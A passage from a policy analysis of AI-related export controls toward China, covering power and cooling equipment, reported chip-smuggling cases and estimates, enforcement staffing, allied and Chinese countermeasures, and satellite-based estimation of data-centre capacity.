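The Huawei cluster needs 2.4 times as much power, or about 330 megawatts more, which three or four extra 100 MVA transformers could deliver. At 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $170 million a year, compared with several billion dollars for 100,000 B300s. The 2.4 ratio is approximate because it compares peak speeds, and real workloads also depend on memory and networking. It will also change as both companies release new chips.

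China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in each of 2024 and 2025, and the Huawei cluster's 0.56 gigawatts is about 0.14 percent of one year's addition. This comparison makes the cluster's share look too small, because much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated output. Growth in electricity use is a fairer measure. It has been at least 500 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to 57 gigawatts of continuous power, and the last row of the table uses that figure.

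Estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 run from about 60,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, so the cluster in the example is about as big as a year of Huawei's production. If China could make as many accelerators as American companies, around 7 million B300-equivalents in 2026, those chips would need about 39 gigawatts at Huawei's efficiency, or two-thirds of a year's growth in Chinese electricity use. China would have to plan carefully for that load, but it is far from making that many chips.

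A shortage of memory would limit China's AI data centre expansion before a shortage of power or cooling equipment did. The IEA cites an estimate that world production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, and China cannot legally buy the best of that memory. Chinese officials also don't seem worried about a lack of sites. China registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators in 2025, while senior officials, including the president, warned against building too many data centres. Developers have recently cancelled many projects.

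Power can still be short in particular places. Most customers are in eastern cities, and the government's "East Data, West Compute" programme moves computing inland and connects it by optical fibre. A shortage near Shanghai would make some services slower to respond, but models can be trained almost anywhere with enough electricity.

### The case for controls

Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal to restrict sales of transformers, turbines or cooling equipment to Chinese data centres. Supporters would have to assemble the case from what is known about the market, but it is better than the lack of a proposal suggests.

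The case that controls on power equipment would work starts with the scarcity of gas turbines. Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) reports that GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in August, with deliveries running to 2031. Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts on order, and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of its largest models. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi executive put delivery times at five years. A buyer who lost a place in these queues could not quickly get another.

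The same backlog would make a control unusually cheap for the countries imposing it. Lost sales were the largest cost of American export controls in the 1980s, but a turbine maker that refused a Chinese order today could sell the turbine to the next customer in the queue. This advantage may not last. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* projects that annual manufacturing capacity will grow by more than half, to 102 gigawatts, by 2030, and warns that weaker demand could leave factories underused.

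Large equipment would also be easier to police than chips. A smuggler can hide accelerators in a suitcase, but a big turbine weighs hundreds of tonnes and only a few companies can make one. The maker knows where it is going, installs it and usually services it for years, so a government would keep some leverage after the sale. However, size does not guarantee detection, as the Toshiba Machine case showed.

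Timing is perhaps the best argument for these controls. Data-centre developers order turbines and large transformers years before they install any chips, so a government that controlled this equipment could already affect a site planned for 2030, before anyone has made its accelerators. It would also have some influence over sites that would use smuggled or Chinese chips, which American chip rules do little to stop.

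This assumes that a site needs the particular machine the coalition refuses to sell, but chips run equally well on electricity from coal, sunlight or gas. A government can also decide who gets electricity first. Just as the Soviet army could claim trucks ahead of farms, Beijing could favour AI data centres over aluminium smelters, so that any shortage would fall on other users.

### A turbine, a transformer and a coolant distribution unit

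Large gas turbines come closest among power equipment to meeting the requirement that only the coalition makes the item. Three coalition companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, have about 66 percent of the world's turbine manufacturing capacity, and BloombergNEF expects their share to reach 70 percent by 2030. Turbines are also easy to trace. But they are not specific to AI. Public power plants buy the same models. Data centres accounted for only about 25 percent of Siemens Energy's record 102 orders in a single quarter (Jiang, 2026, *Global gas turbine capacity shifts toward China as demand surges*).

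China depends partly on foreign turbines. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power plants, found that GE Vernova was supplying 39 percent of the turbines for the gas plants under construction in China, which totaled about 46 gigawatts. It supplied them directly or through a joint venture with Harbin Electric. The joint venture would complicate export controls, because some of the factories, workers and drawings are already in China.

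China could still need years to match the best foreign turbines. Jiang reports that Chinese turbines trail the leading foreign ones in efficiency and operating hours, and that China has little experience of exporting complete machines. In November 2025, Dongfang Electric did export a Chinese-developed 50-megawatt turbine to Kazakhstan. China seems better placed than the Soviet Union was after the Siberian pipeline sanctions, when rushed domestic 25-megawatt turbines kept breaking down.

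China could replace the electricity much more easily than the turbines. S&P Global expects China's gas fleet to grow from about 164 gigawatts in 2025 to 270 gigawatts in 2035, or roughly 11 gigawatts a year. If the coalition blocked all foreign turbines and Chinese makers filled none of the gap, China would lose less than 3 percent of the generating capacity it adds each year. Gas plants are especially useful because they can start quickly when the wind drops, and coastal provinces use them for this. Batteries, which China makes in huge numbers, can do some of the same work.

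China also supplies parts to foreign turbine makers. Jiang reports that Chinese producers of precision castings and other components have orders from GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi, and GE Vernova has been adding Chinese suppliers. BloombergNEF finds that parts and materials such as turbine blades, forgings and special alloys now limit deliveries more than final assembly does. If China refused to supply components, it could therefore slow production of the turbines that American data centres are waiting for.

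A control on transformers would fail because China is the world's largest exporter of big ones. Transformers are also among the least specialised items in a data centre. Every grid, railway and steelworks uses them, and according to Kizhakedath, the US Energy Department has counted more than 80,000 varieties of the smaller distribution type in the United States alone. A control based on power rating would not single out AI, because a 100 MVA transformer does the same job for a data centre as for a town. Large transformers are easy to find, but a government that located one in a Chinese data centre would have nothing to withhold, because Chinese companies can repair or replace it.

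**Coolant distribution units** are the most specialised of the three. Offices and factories rarely need to pump filtered liquid through racks of computers, so a control with a threshold for heat removed per unit would mostly affect AI data centres and supercomputers. CoCom's drafters used a similar approach to distinguish the air filters in chip factories from those in hospitals. The 100,000 B300s in our example would need about 200 units of one megawatt each.

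Coolant distribution units (CDUs) would be hard to control because they are built from ordinary parts. Pumps, plate heat exchangers, filters and valves all have large civilian markets, and a competent engineering company can combine them into a working unit in months. Chinese firms already sell complete CDUs. Customs officers would also struggle to tell CDUs from other industrial pumping equipment, and the seller may have little contact with the buyer after the sale.

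Chinese buyers could avoid a control on coolant distribution units (CDUs) altogether by choosing chips that can be air-cooled. The H200, for example, is a controlled chip that can run in air-cooled servers. Air cooling requires spreading the chips over more racks, which takes more floor space and longer cables, but China has plenty of room inland. A CDU control would slightly hinder China's densest clusters and barely affect the rest.

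### Chinese-linked data centres in other countries

Chinese technology companies also run AI workloads abroad, where they can't draw on China's grid or the full range of its industry. The IEA counts more than 6 gigawatts of proposed data centres in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia as a main driver. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich described two sites that YTL Power was developing just across the border from Singapore. One would host a large Nvidia cluster, and GDS, a Chinese data-centre operator, was running a site across the street.

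Coalition turbines matter less in China than in Vietnam and the Philippines, where gas plants have relied entirely on GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, according to Argus Media, an energy news service. The three companies have taken about 90 percent of the world's orders for heavy-duty gas turbines since 2015. BloombergNEF's lower figure of 66 percent measures factory capacity and includes smaller turbines. A refusal to sell could delay new generating capacity in Vietnam and the Philippines for years.

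But the Philippine grid operator can't send one turbine's output only to approved customers, so a ban aimed at a few Chinese tenants would leave homes and factories short of power too. The United States also needs governments in the region to help find smuggled chips, and a ban would give them less reason to do so. Buyers could meanwhile turn to Chinese turbine makers. Jiang reports that Chinese companies have delivered turbines mainly to emerging economies, where customers care more about price and reliability than about peak efficiency.

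A narrower control could cover only turbines and generators that a data centre buys for itself. The exporter would then know the site, the owner and probably the main tenant. But few foreign sites seem to need such equipment. Developers had announced or started only around 13 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres outside the United States, against a world total of more than 100 gigawatts. On-site power is also expensive, because an operator without a reliable grid needs spare machines. The IEA estimates that such a site has to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses, so our 233-megawatt cluster would need about 300 to 400 megawatts of turbines.

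Transformers, batteries and cooling equipment offer much less leverage, since a data centre in Malaysia can buy all of them from China. Latin American countries already get nearly two-thirds of their imported power transformers from China.

Host governments have more control over new data centres than any equipment exporter does, because they decide who may connect to the grid. Singapore paused new data-centre projects in 2019 and has since invited companies to compete for 200 megawatts of additional capacity. If Malaysia or Indonesia required data centres to disclose their tenants as a condition of grid connection, the government could learn who was using the power, even without export controls on transformers.

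The November 2026 remote-access rule also covers many of these sites. If officials use it to refuse a site its chips, requiring a licence for the turbine as well adds nothing. An equipment control would help only where the tenant already has its chips, has smuggled them or uses Chinese ones. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so a site using them would need more power equipment, but so few are available that China has little reason to send many abroad.

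### American reliance on Chinese equipment

The United States currently restricts imports of this equipment rather than exports. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order signed on 26 August, allows the Energy Department to block imports and installations of foreign electrical equipment that it considers dangerous. The order covers substation transformers, gas turbines, backup generators, large batteries and UPS systems for critical infrastructure. The stated risks are a sudden loss of supply and hidden remote access that could let a foreign government interfere with the grid. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026), the order mainly affects China and Russia, and the rules are due by 24 December.

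American data centres are heavily exposed to restrictions on Chinese power equipment. *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, an analysis by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, estimates that the order could affect more than $22 billion of imports since the start of 2025, almost all from China. The firm puts the US shortage of power transformers at 15 percent in 2026. Utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier ban, but data-centre developers have bought Chinese transformers, especially those of 100 MVA and above, to get them sooner. It is still unclear whether the Energy Department will treat equipment at a data centre as part of the bulk-power system.

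Batteries are a bigger dependency than transformers, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, a report by a group that campaigns for tariffs and domestic manufacturing:

| US imports | China's share at an earlier date | China's share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries | 71% (2023) | 59% |
| Transformers | 27% (2020) | 10% |
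| Switchgear | 14% (2020) | 6% |

The group suspects that some Chinese transformers now reach the United States through Vietnam. Between 2020 and 2025, Chinese exports to Vietnam in this category rose by $1.5 billion, and Vietnam's exports to the United States rose by nearly the same amount. This is some evidence of rerouting, but the customs category also includes power supplies and phone chargers, which Vietnam's electronics factories may import for their own products. The breadth of the category also makes the 10 percent figure a poor guide to large grid transformers. The report's count of high-power units is a better guide, and it shows that the United States imported more than 8,000 from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022.

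China also supplies materials used to make this equipment. The IEA estimates that China supplies 99 percent of refined gallium, about half of silicon carbide, and about 60 percent of the ferrite cores used in solid-state transformers, a new type that could replace some conventional transformers in AI data centres. Even if American factories assemble more of the finished equipment, as they have begun to do with batteries, they could still depend on China for these materials.

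China could respond to a control on turbines or cooling equipment by restricting its own exports, as it has done before. The Coalition for a Prosperous America notes that China banned shipments to the United States of antimony, a metal used in the lead-acid batteries that provide most American UPS power, and in July 2025 restricted exports of the technology for making lithium iron phosphate battery materials. The Soviet Union could threaten to withhold oil and gas, but Western industry did not rely on it for machinery.

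China would also have more time to adjust in such an exchange. Turbines that a Chinese utility orders now would take about five years to arrive, so if suppliers refused the order, China would have that long to build coal plants, solar farms or its own turbines. American developers are already short of equipment. The coalition's report cited forecasts from April 2026 that almost half of the US data centres planned for the year would be delayed or cancelled, partly for lack of transformers, switchgear and batteries. If China stopped selling batteries to American developers, they would feel the effect within months.

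## Could today's governments enforce a longer list?

Governments could probably enforce a slightly longer list if the new items were specialised machines with few buyers, but they are already struggling to enforce the present one. By one estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The American agency responsible has about 300 enforcement positions worldwide.

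### How smuggled chips reach China

The largest known case involves servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the Justice Department alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

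The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy auditors, whereas Toshiba Machine deceived Japanese officials with a model that existed only on paper. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there in August 2025. That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded a broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is at large.

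Other cases used simpler methods:

- **False destinations.** Police arrested a Californian chief executive in October 2026 over $300 million of servers that had allegedly gone through Malaysia and Singapore on false papers (Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Werner Bruchhausen's goods went to Moscow through Switzerland and Austria in much the same way.
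- **False labels.** A Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case covering at least $160 million of chips that it exported or tried to export, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors in Houston also allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand, SANDKYAN. Bruchhausen's staff wrote "electricals" on their declarations.
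- **Sham buyers.** In Florida, prosecutors say that a property company with no completed property deals bought chips for China. Richard Mueller had used dummy firms to buy his VAX computers.
- **Purchases inside the United States.** A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced chips and leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). Bruchhausen also started with companies in California, because a domestic purchase needs no export licence.

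Shell companies are easy to replace. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite American officials who said that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set one up within days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

### How much gets through?

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The estimate combines two calculations and has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

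In one calculation based on exports, Epoch added up the publicly alleged smuggling cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, and got a median of 530,000.

The other calculation starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of these dealers. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and added a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. With similar assumptions for 2025, this gave about 700,000 chips.

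The detection rate matters most to the first calculation, and nobody knows what it is. Epoch based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Two cases also account for about 90 percent of the alleged total: Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that uses public records, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. The missing chips could still be outside China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went there.

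Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates aren't independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Part of the $3.2 billion gap may come from bookkeeping, because customs services don't always assign goods to the same country. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and is about as large as the alleged Super Micro purchases.

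### The bureau's staff and workload

The Bureau of Industry and Security handles both licensing and enforcement. In June 2025 GAO published figures showing how its workload had grown:

| | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 |
| Positions in the licensing unit | 217 | 218 (2024) |
| Applications per position | 114 | 174 |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 |
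| Checks per 100 applications | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 |

The licensing unit is doing about 50% more work with the same number of people. Inspections have grown almost as fast as applications, but inspectors still visit only about one buyer for every 25 applications, and some visits take place before the bureau decides on the licence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) proposes increasing enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. The bureau has $235 million for the 2026 financial year and wants $450 million for 2027 (Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*). It had asked Congress for $303 million for 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*,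 2025).

An agency head asking for money has reason to stress a staff shortage. GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, and the bureau did not give GAO the model behind its staffing requests. The smuggling cases are better evidence that the bureau needs more people.

Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. The biggest recent settlement, $252 million, was with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment that reached a forbidden buyer through another country. Large fines give companies like Applied Materials, which have plenty to lose, a reason to check their customers, but they do little to deter a shell company in Malaysia that can quickly close.

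### What ordinary equipment would add

If the United States added ordinary die bonders and transformers to the list for China, and exporters sent in 10,000 more applications a year as a result, the bureau would need about 57 more people to process them at the 2023 rate. Its 2027 request includes only 38 new engineers and technical experts for the licensing unit, and Kessler wants them mainly to support enforcement. *More Guards, No Guides*, a commentary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes the whole increase as almost entirely for enforcement. Exporters could therefore expect longer waits, including for licences unrelated to AI.

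The 10,000 is only an illustration, but most of these applications would probably concern harmless sales, as they did in the 1980s.

A longer list would weaken inspections more than licensing. Almost any cluster of H100s is worth an inspector's visit because the chips are made for AI work. But if 2 percent of the bonders sold to China ended up packaging AI chips, inspectors choosing buyers at random would make about 50 visits for each such machine they found. They might also fail to recognise one, since a factory can use the same bonder for phone chips on the day of the visit and AI processors a week later. American inspectors also need the cooperation of China's Commerce Ministry to visit a Chinese factory.

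Hybrid bonders would add far less work, because so few are sold that the bureau could examine each sale. But Chinese buyers would have more reason to smuggle them. Smugglers have little to gain from ordinary bonders and transformers, because Chinese companies sell their own.

### Do control lists always grow?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that short control lists naturally grow long. Officials begin with a few military technologies, but a modern army draws on the whole economy, so they keep finding civilian goods that could help it. Presidents also use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, as Carter did after the invasion of Afghanistan. Members of Congress gain by accusing officials of letting something through, so officials add items to be safe. The longer list produces more licence applications and more violations to investigate, which weakens enforcement. Allies then see their companies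 losing sales while others cheat, and they stop cooperating.

The American record since 2022 fits the first part of this argument quite well:

- **October 2022:** new entries for advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related software.
- **October 2023:** several dozen more technologies and materials for chipmaking, and licence requirements for 43 more countries.
- **December 2024:** 24 more types of chipmaking tool, high-bandwidth memory, and 140 more companies on the Entity List.
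- **Early 2025:** about 80 more Chinese companies on the Entity List.
- **November 2026:** remote access to chips, and licences for five more countries.

A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard", meaning the range of controlled technology.

But the United States has also loosened controls. Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip-design software to China in 2025 and then allowed them again, and in January 2026 the bureau opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200. The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. CoCom's history also gives the argument less support than Lind and Mastanduno suggest. Its embargo list shrank from 285 items in 1952 to 118 in 1958, largely because European members wanted to trade and could block any item they disliked. Allies have no such vote on the American list, so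 the argument may apply better to the United States today than to CoCom.

The evidence that the list's growth has weakened enforcement is mixed. Licensing staff have more to do, but fines have risen and investigators have broken up several large smuggling rings. Epoch found that smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, partly because the government banned more chips, which made them more profitable to smuggle. Allies have delayed and complained, but none has openly ordered its companies to ignore American controls, as France did in 1982.

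Most additions to the list so far have covered chips and the machines that make them, and several closed gaps that Chinese buyers were using. Controls on ordinary bonders or transformers would affect industries that have little to do with AI, which is the kind of expansion Lind and Mastanduno warn about.

### Better tracking and targeted additions

Supporters of controls reply, with some good examples, that governments can fix leaks without a much longer list. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay under the 2022 limits, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. Chinese companies bought huge quantities of high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. In one Los Angeles smuggling case, the papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. They do under the November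 2026 rule, although the exemption for companies with US headquarters may leave an opening for the kind of firm that CBS found.

A chip registry would record each chip's owner, location and later sales. Inspectors could then check a small random sample of a company's chips. If 5 percent were missing, a sample of 59 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The inspectors would have to run each sampled chip and confirm its identity electronically, because a replica with the right sticker would pass a simple count.

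A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 kilometres away. A round trip between them would therefore take at least 19 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds can't be in China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip has been moved, since the network may be congested. A smuggler can't make the reply faster unless he extracts the key and uses it on a machine closer to the server.

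The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips before export and require exporters to report any chip they learned had been diverted. Congress was still considering chip-tracking bills in early December 2026. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, but smugglers are unlikely to install it, so it would mostly help honest customers show that they are following the rules.

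A compulsory check would catch the crudest frauds, such as the replicas in the Super Micro case, which could not have answered a message. It would do less about chips already in China or chips kept off the internet, although a chip that stopped responding would give investigators a lead. Requiring these features could also reduce sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, and foreign customers who fear such functions may prefer other suppliers.

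Similar tracking is possible for some equipment. Japanese machine-tool makers fit sensors that lock a machine if its owner moves it without permission, and makers of hybrid bonders could do the same. That would show if a bonder left an approved factory, but not which chips it was joining. A transformer works without a processor or a network connection, so its owner could disconnect a tracker.

### What the allies can do by law

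American officials have often blamed weak foreign laws for gaps in the coalition. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey from early 2025, found that the allies had enough power to restrict particular machines but lacked most of the other American tools:

| Kind of control | United States | Main allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Can set rules for one country | Can add items on their own, but rarely name a country |
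| Named buyers | Entity List | EU members must use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower lists |
| Forbidden uses | Weapons and advanced chipmaking | Mostly weapons and military uses |
| Services, such as repairs | Covers advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction, though South Korea and Taiwan use other laws |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

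The Netherlands and Japan used existing powers to restrict chipmaking tools in 2023, in Japan's case under a 1949 law. Taiwan went further in June 2025 by putting Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. So the Dutch or Japanese governments could restrict hybrid bonders if they chose to.

Limits on these governments' powers still matter after they impose controls. When Japan restricted chemicals for South Korean chipmakers in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. A Dutch control on bonders could fail in the same way if a manufacturer moved its assembly abroad. Delays before controls take effect are another problem. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their chip-tool controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023,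 mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

Allies also have more to lose than they did under CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10 percent of members' total trade, according to Lind and Mastanduno, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Most of these countries feel less threatened by China than Western Europe did by the Soviet Union.

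The foreign direct product rule lets Washington act without its allies. Since December 2024 it has covered some foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American technology, which in practice means almost any chip. The rule could reach modern bonders, which are full of electronics. It would give Washington much less power over transformers, which need few chips or none, and no practical power over those that Chinese companies make and sell at home.

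Heavy use of the rule gives foreign companies a reason to design American parts out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno cite the world satellite market, where the American share fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005 after the United States tightened its export rules. European makers were also improving in those years, which probably contributed to the fall. American parts are much harder to replace in chipmaking tools, so the damage there would take longer to appear.

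### How China can retaliate

China has copied much of the American system. CSIS counted at least five laws since 2020 that give Beijing new economic weapons, including a list of restricted foreign buyers and the power to control goods made abroad. It has also used its dominance in minerals:

| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use |
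| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, some of them needed for strong magnets |
| October 2025 | Licences for more rare earths, and for some foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |

China's April 2025 licence requirement stopped production at some Western car factories within weeks, because manufacturers had little stock. Washington made two concessions that year. Lind and Mastanduno report that it allowed sales of the H20 and chip-design software again, apparently in return for easier access to minerals. After Trump and Xi met in October, it also suspended for a year a new rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it. The rule was aimed at subsidiaries that let listed companies keep buying. Beijing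 in turn suspended its October measures until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026, but kept the April licence requirement. The laws behind all these measures remain in force, so Beijing can tighten its controls again quickly.

Chinese retaliation would hurt the industries meant to give an equipment control its leverage. Makers of bonders, pumps and generators buy rare-earth magnets for their motors, and makers of the newest data-centre power supplies need Chinese gallium. China can also put pressure on one ally at a time. It has told South Korea that Korean companies could lose access to Chinese rare earths for using them in equipment for American military contractors. Washington would need the South Korean government's help with any control on the machines that stack high-bandwidth memory.

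## Can power and cooling equipment reveal where AI chips are?

Power and cooling equipment can reveal most large data centres and roughly how much power each one can use, but not which chips are inside or what they are computing. A government that wants this evidence has a reason not to restrict sales of the equipment, because developers who can buy chillers openly have less need to hide the purchase. The evidence is much weaker for sites below about 10 megawatts, and buyers of smuggled chips could spread them across sites that small.

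### What outsiders can observe

Most of a data centre's cooling equipment stands outside the building. Epoch AI recognises AI sites in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation in one place, according to its *Methodology*. Cooling towers have a few fans several metres across, while air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans. Backup generators are plain boxes lined up beside the hall. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, gas turbines have round exhaust stacks, and a huge building with only loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Some of these signs can be missing, because water-cooled chillers often stand indoors and, in China, a plain building often covers the substation.

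Analysts seldom find a site from images alone. Epoch AI, for example, learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts then searched images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. China is harder to cover without such documents.

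Images are better for checking what developers say about a site. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure of its Ajman site was complete. Images from that month showed that the foundations were unfinished. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where the company had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

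Heat images can show whether the equipment is running. SynMax, a monitoring company, reports in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* that it flew a drone over a 50-megawatt hall with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units were in place but cold, so the hall was not yet operating. Satellites may soon be able to make the same check. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, takes heat images with a resolution of 3.5 metres.

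### Estimating a site's capacity

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, size, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts.

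A permit allows a check on this figure. It gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, and by industry convention three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The computers use somewhat less than this, because power supplies and lights also produce heat. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site at its peak draws 1.2 watts in total for every watt its computers use, and that its cooling capacity lies between the computers' power use and the site's total. The computers in this building can therefore draw about 190 megawatts, within a range of 175 to 210.

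Analysts can't expect such a close match everywhere. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the prediction. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another estimate, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. It expects 80 percent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for the Omaha building means 136 to 266 megawatts. The group tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger.

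Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes worse errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Cooling equipment can also be hard to see. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious external cooling, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

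Power equipment provides a second estimate of a site's power capacity. The Memphis utility said that one of the Colossus substations would supply 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists study inferred the same capacity for another substation of similar size, which matches the further 150 megawatts the utility announced. Cooling equipment alone gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the site, compared with a published figure of 300. Combining sources narrows the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147.

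### Which chips, and what are they doing?

Even an exact power figure leaves the amount of computing uncertain. The table shows how many chips of each of three kinds could run on the Omaha building's 190 megawatts. The counts are based on power figures for complete servers or racks, plus the 14 percent that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment.

| Chip | Number that 190 megawatts could run | Combined speed, with H200s as 1 |
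|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 86,000 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H200 | 133,000 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 114,000 | 0.7 |

Google uses its own chips there. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site is equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100s, but analysts inferred the chip types partly from what Google owned when each part opened. This method is much less useful for a Chinese company, which might own Huawei chips, H200s bought under licence and smuggled B300s, and could cool all three with the same chillers.

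Power monitoring alone also can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But a fast meter at a known site can help distinguish training from answering users' requests. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second because the chips keep pausing to exchange results, while chips answering requests have no common rhythm.

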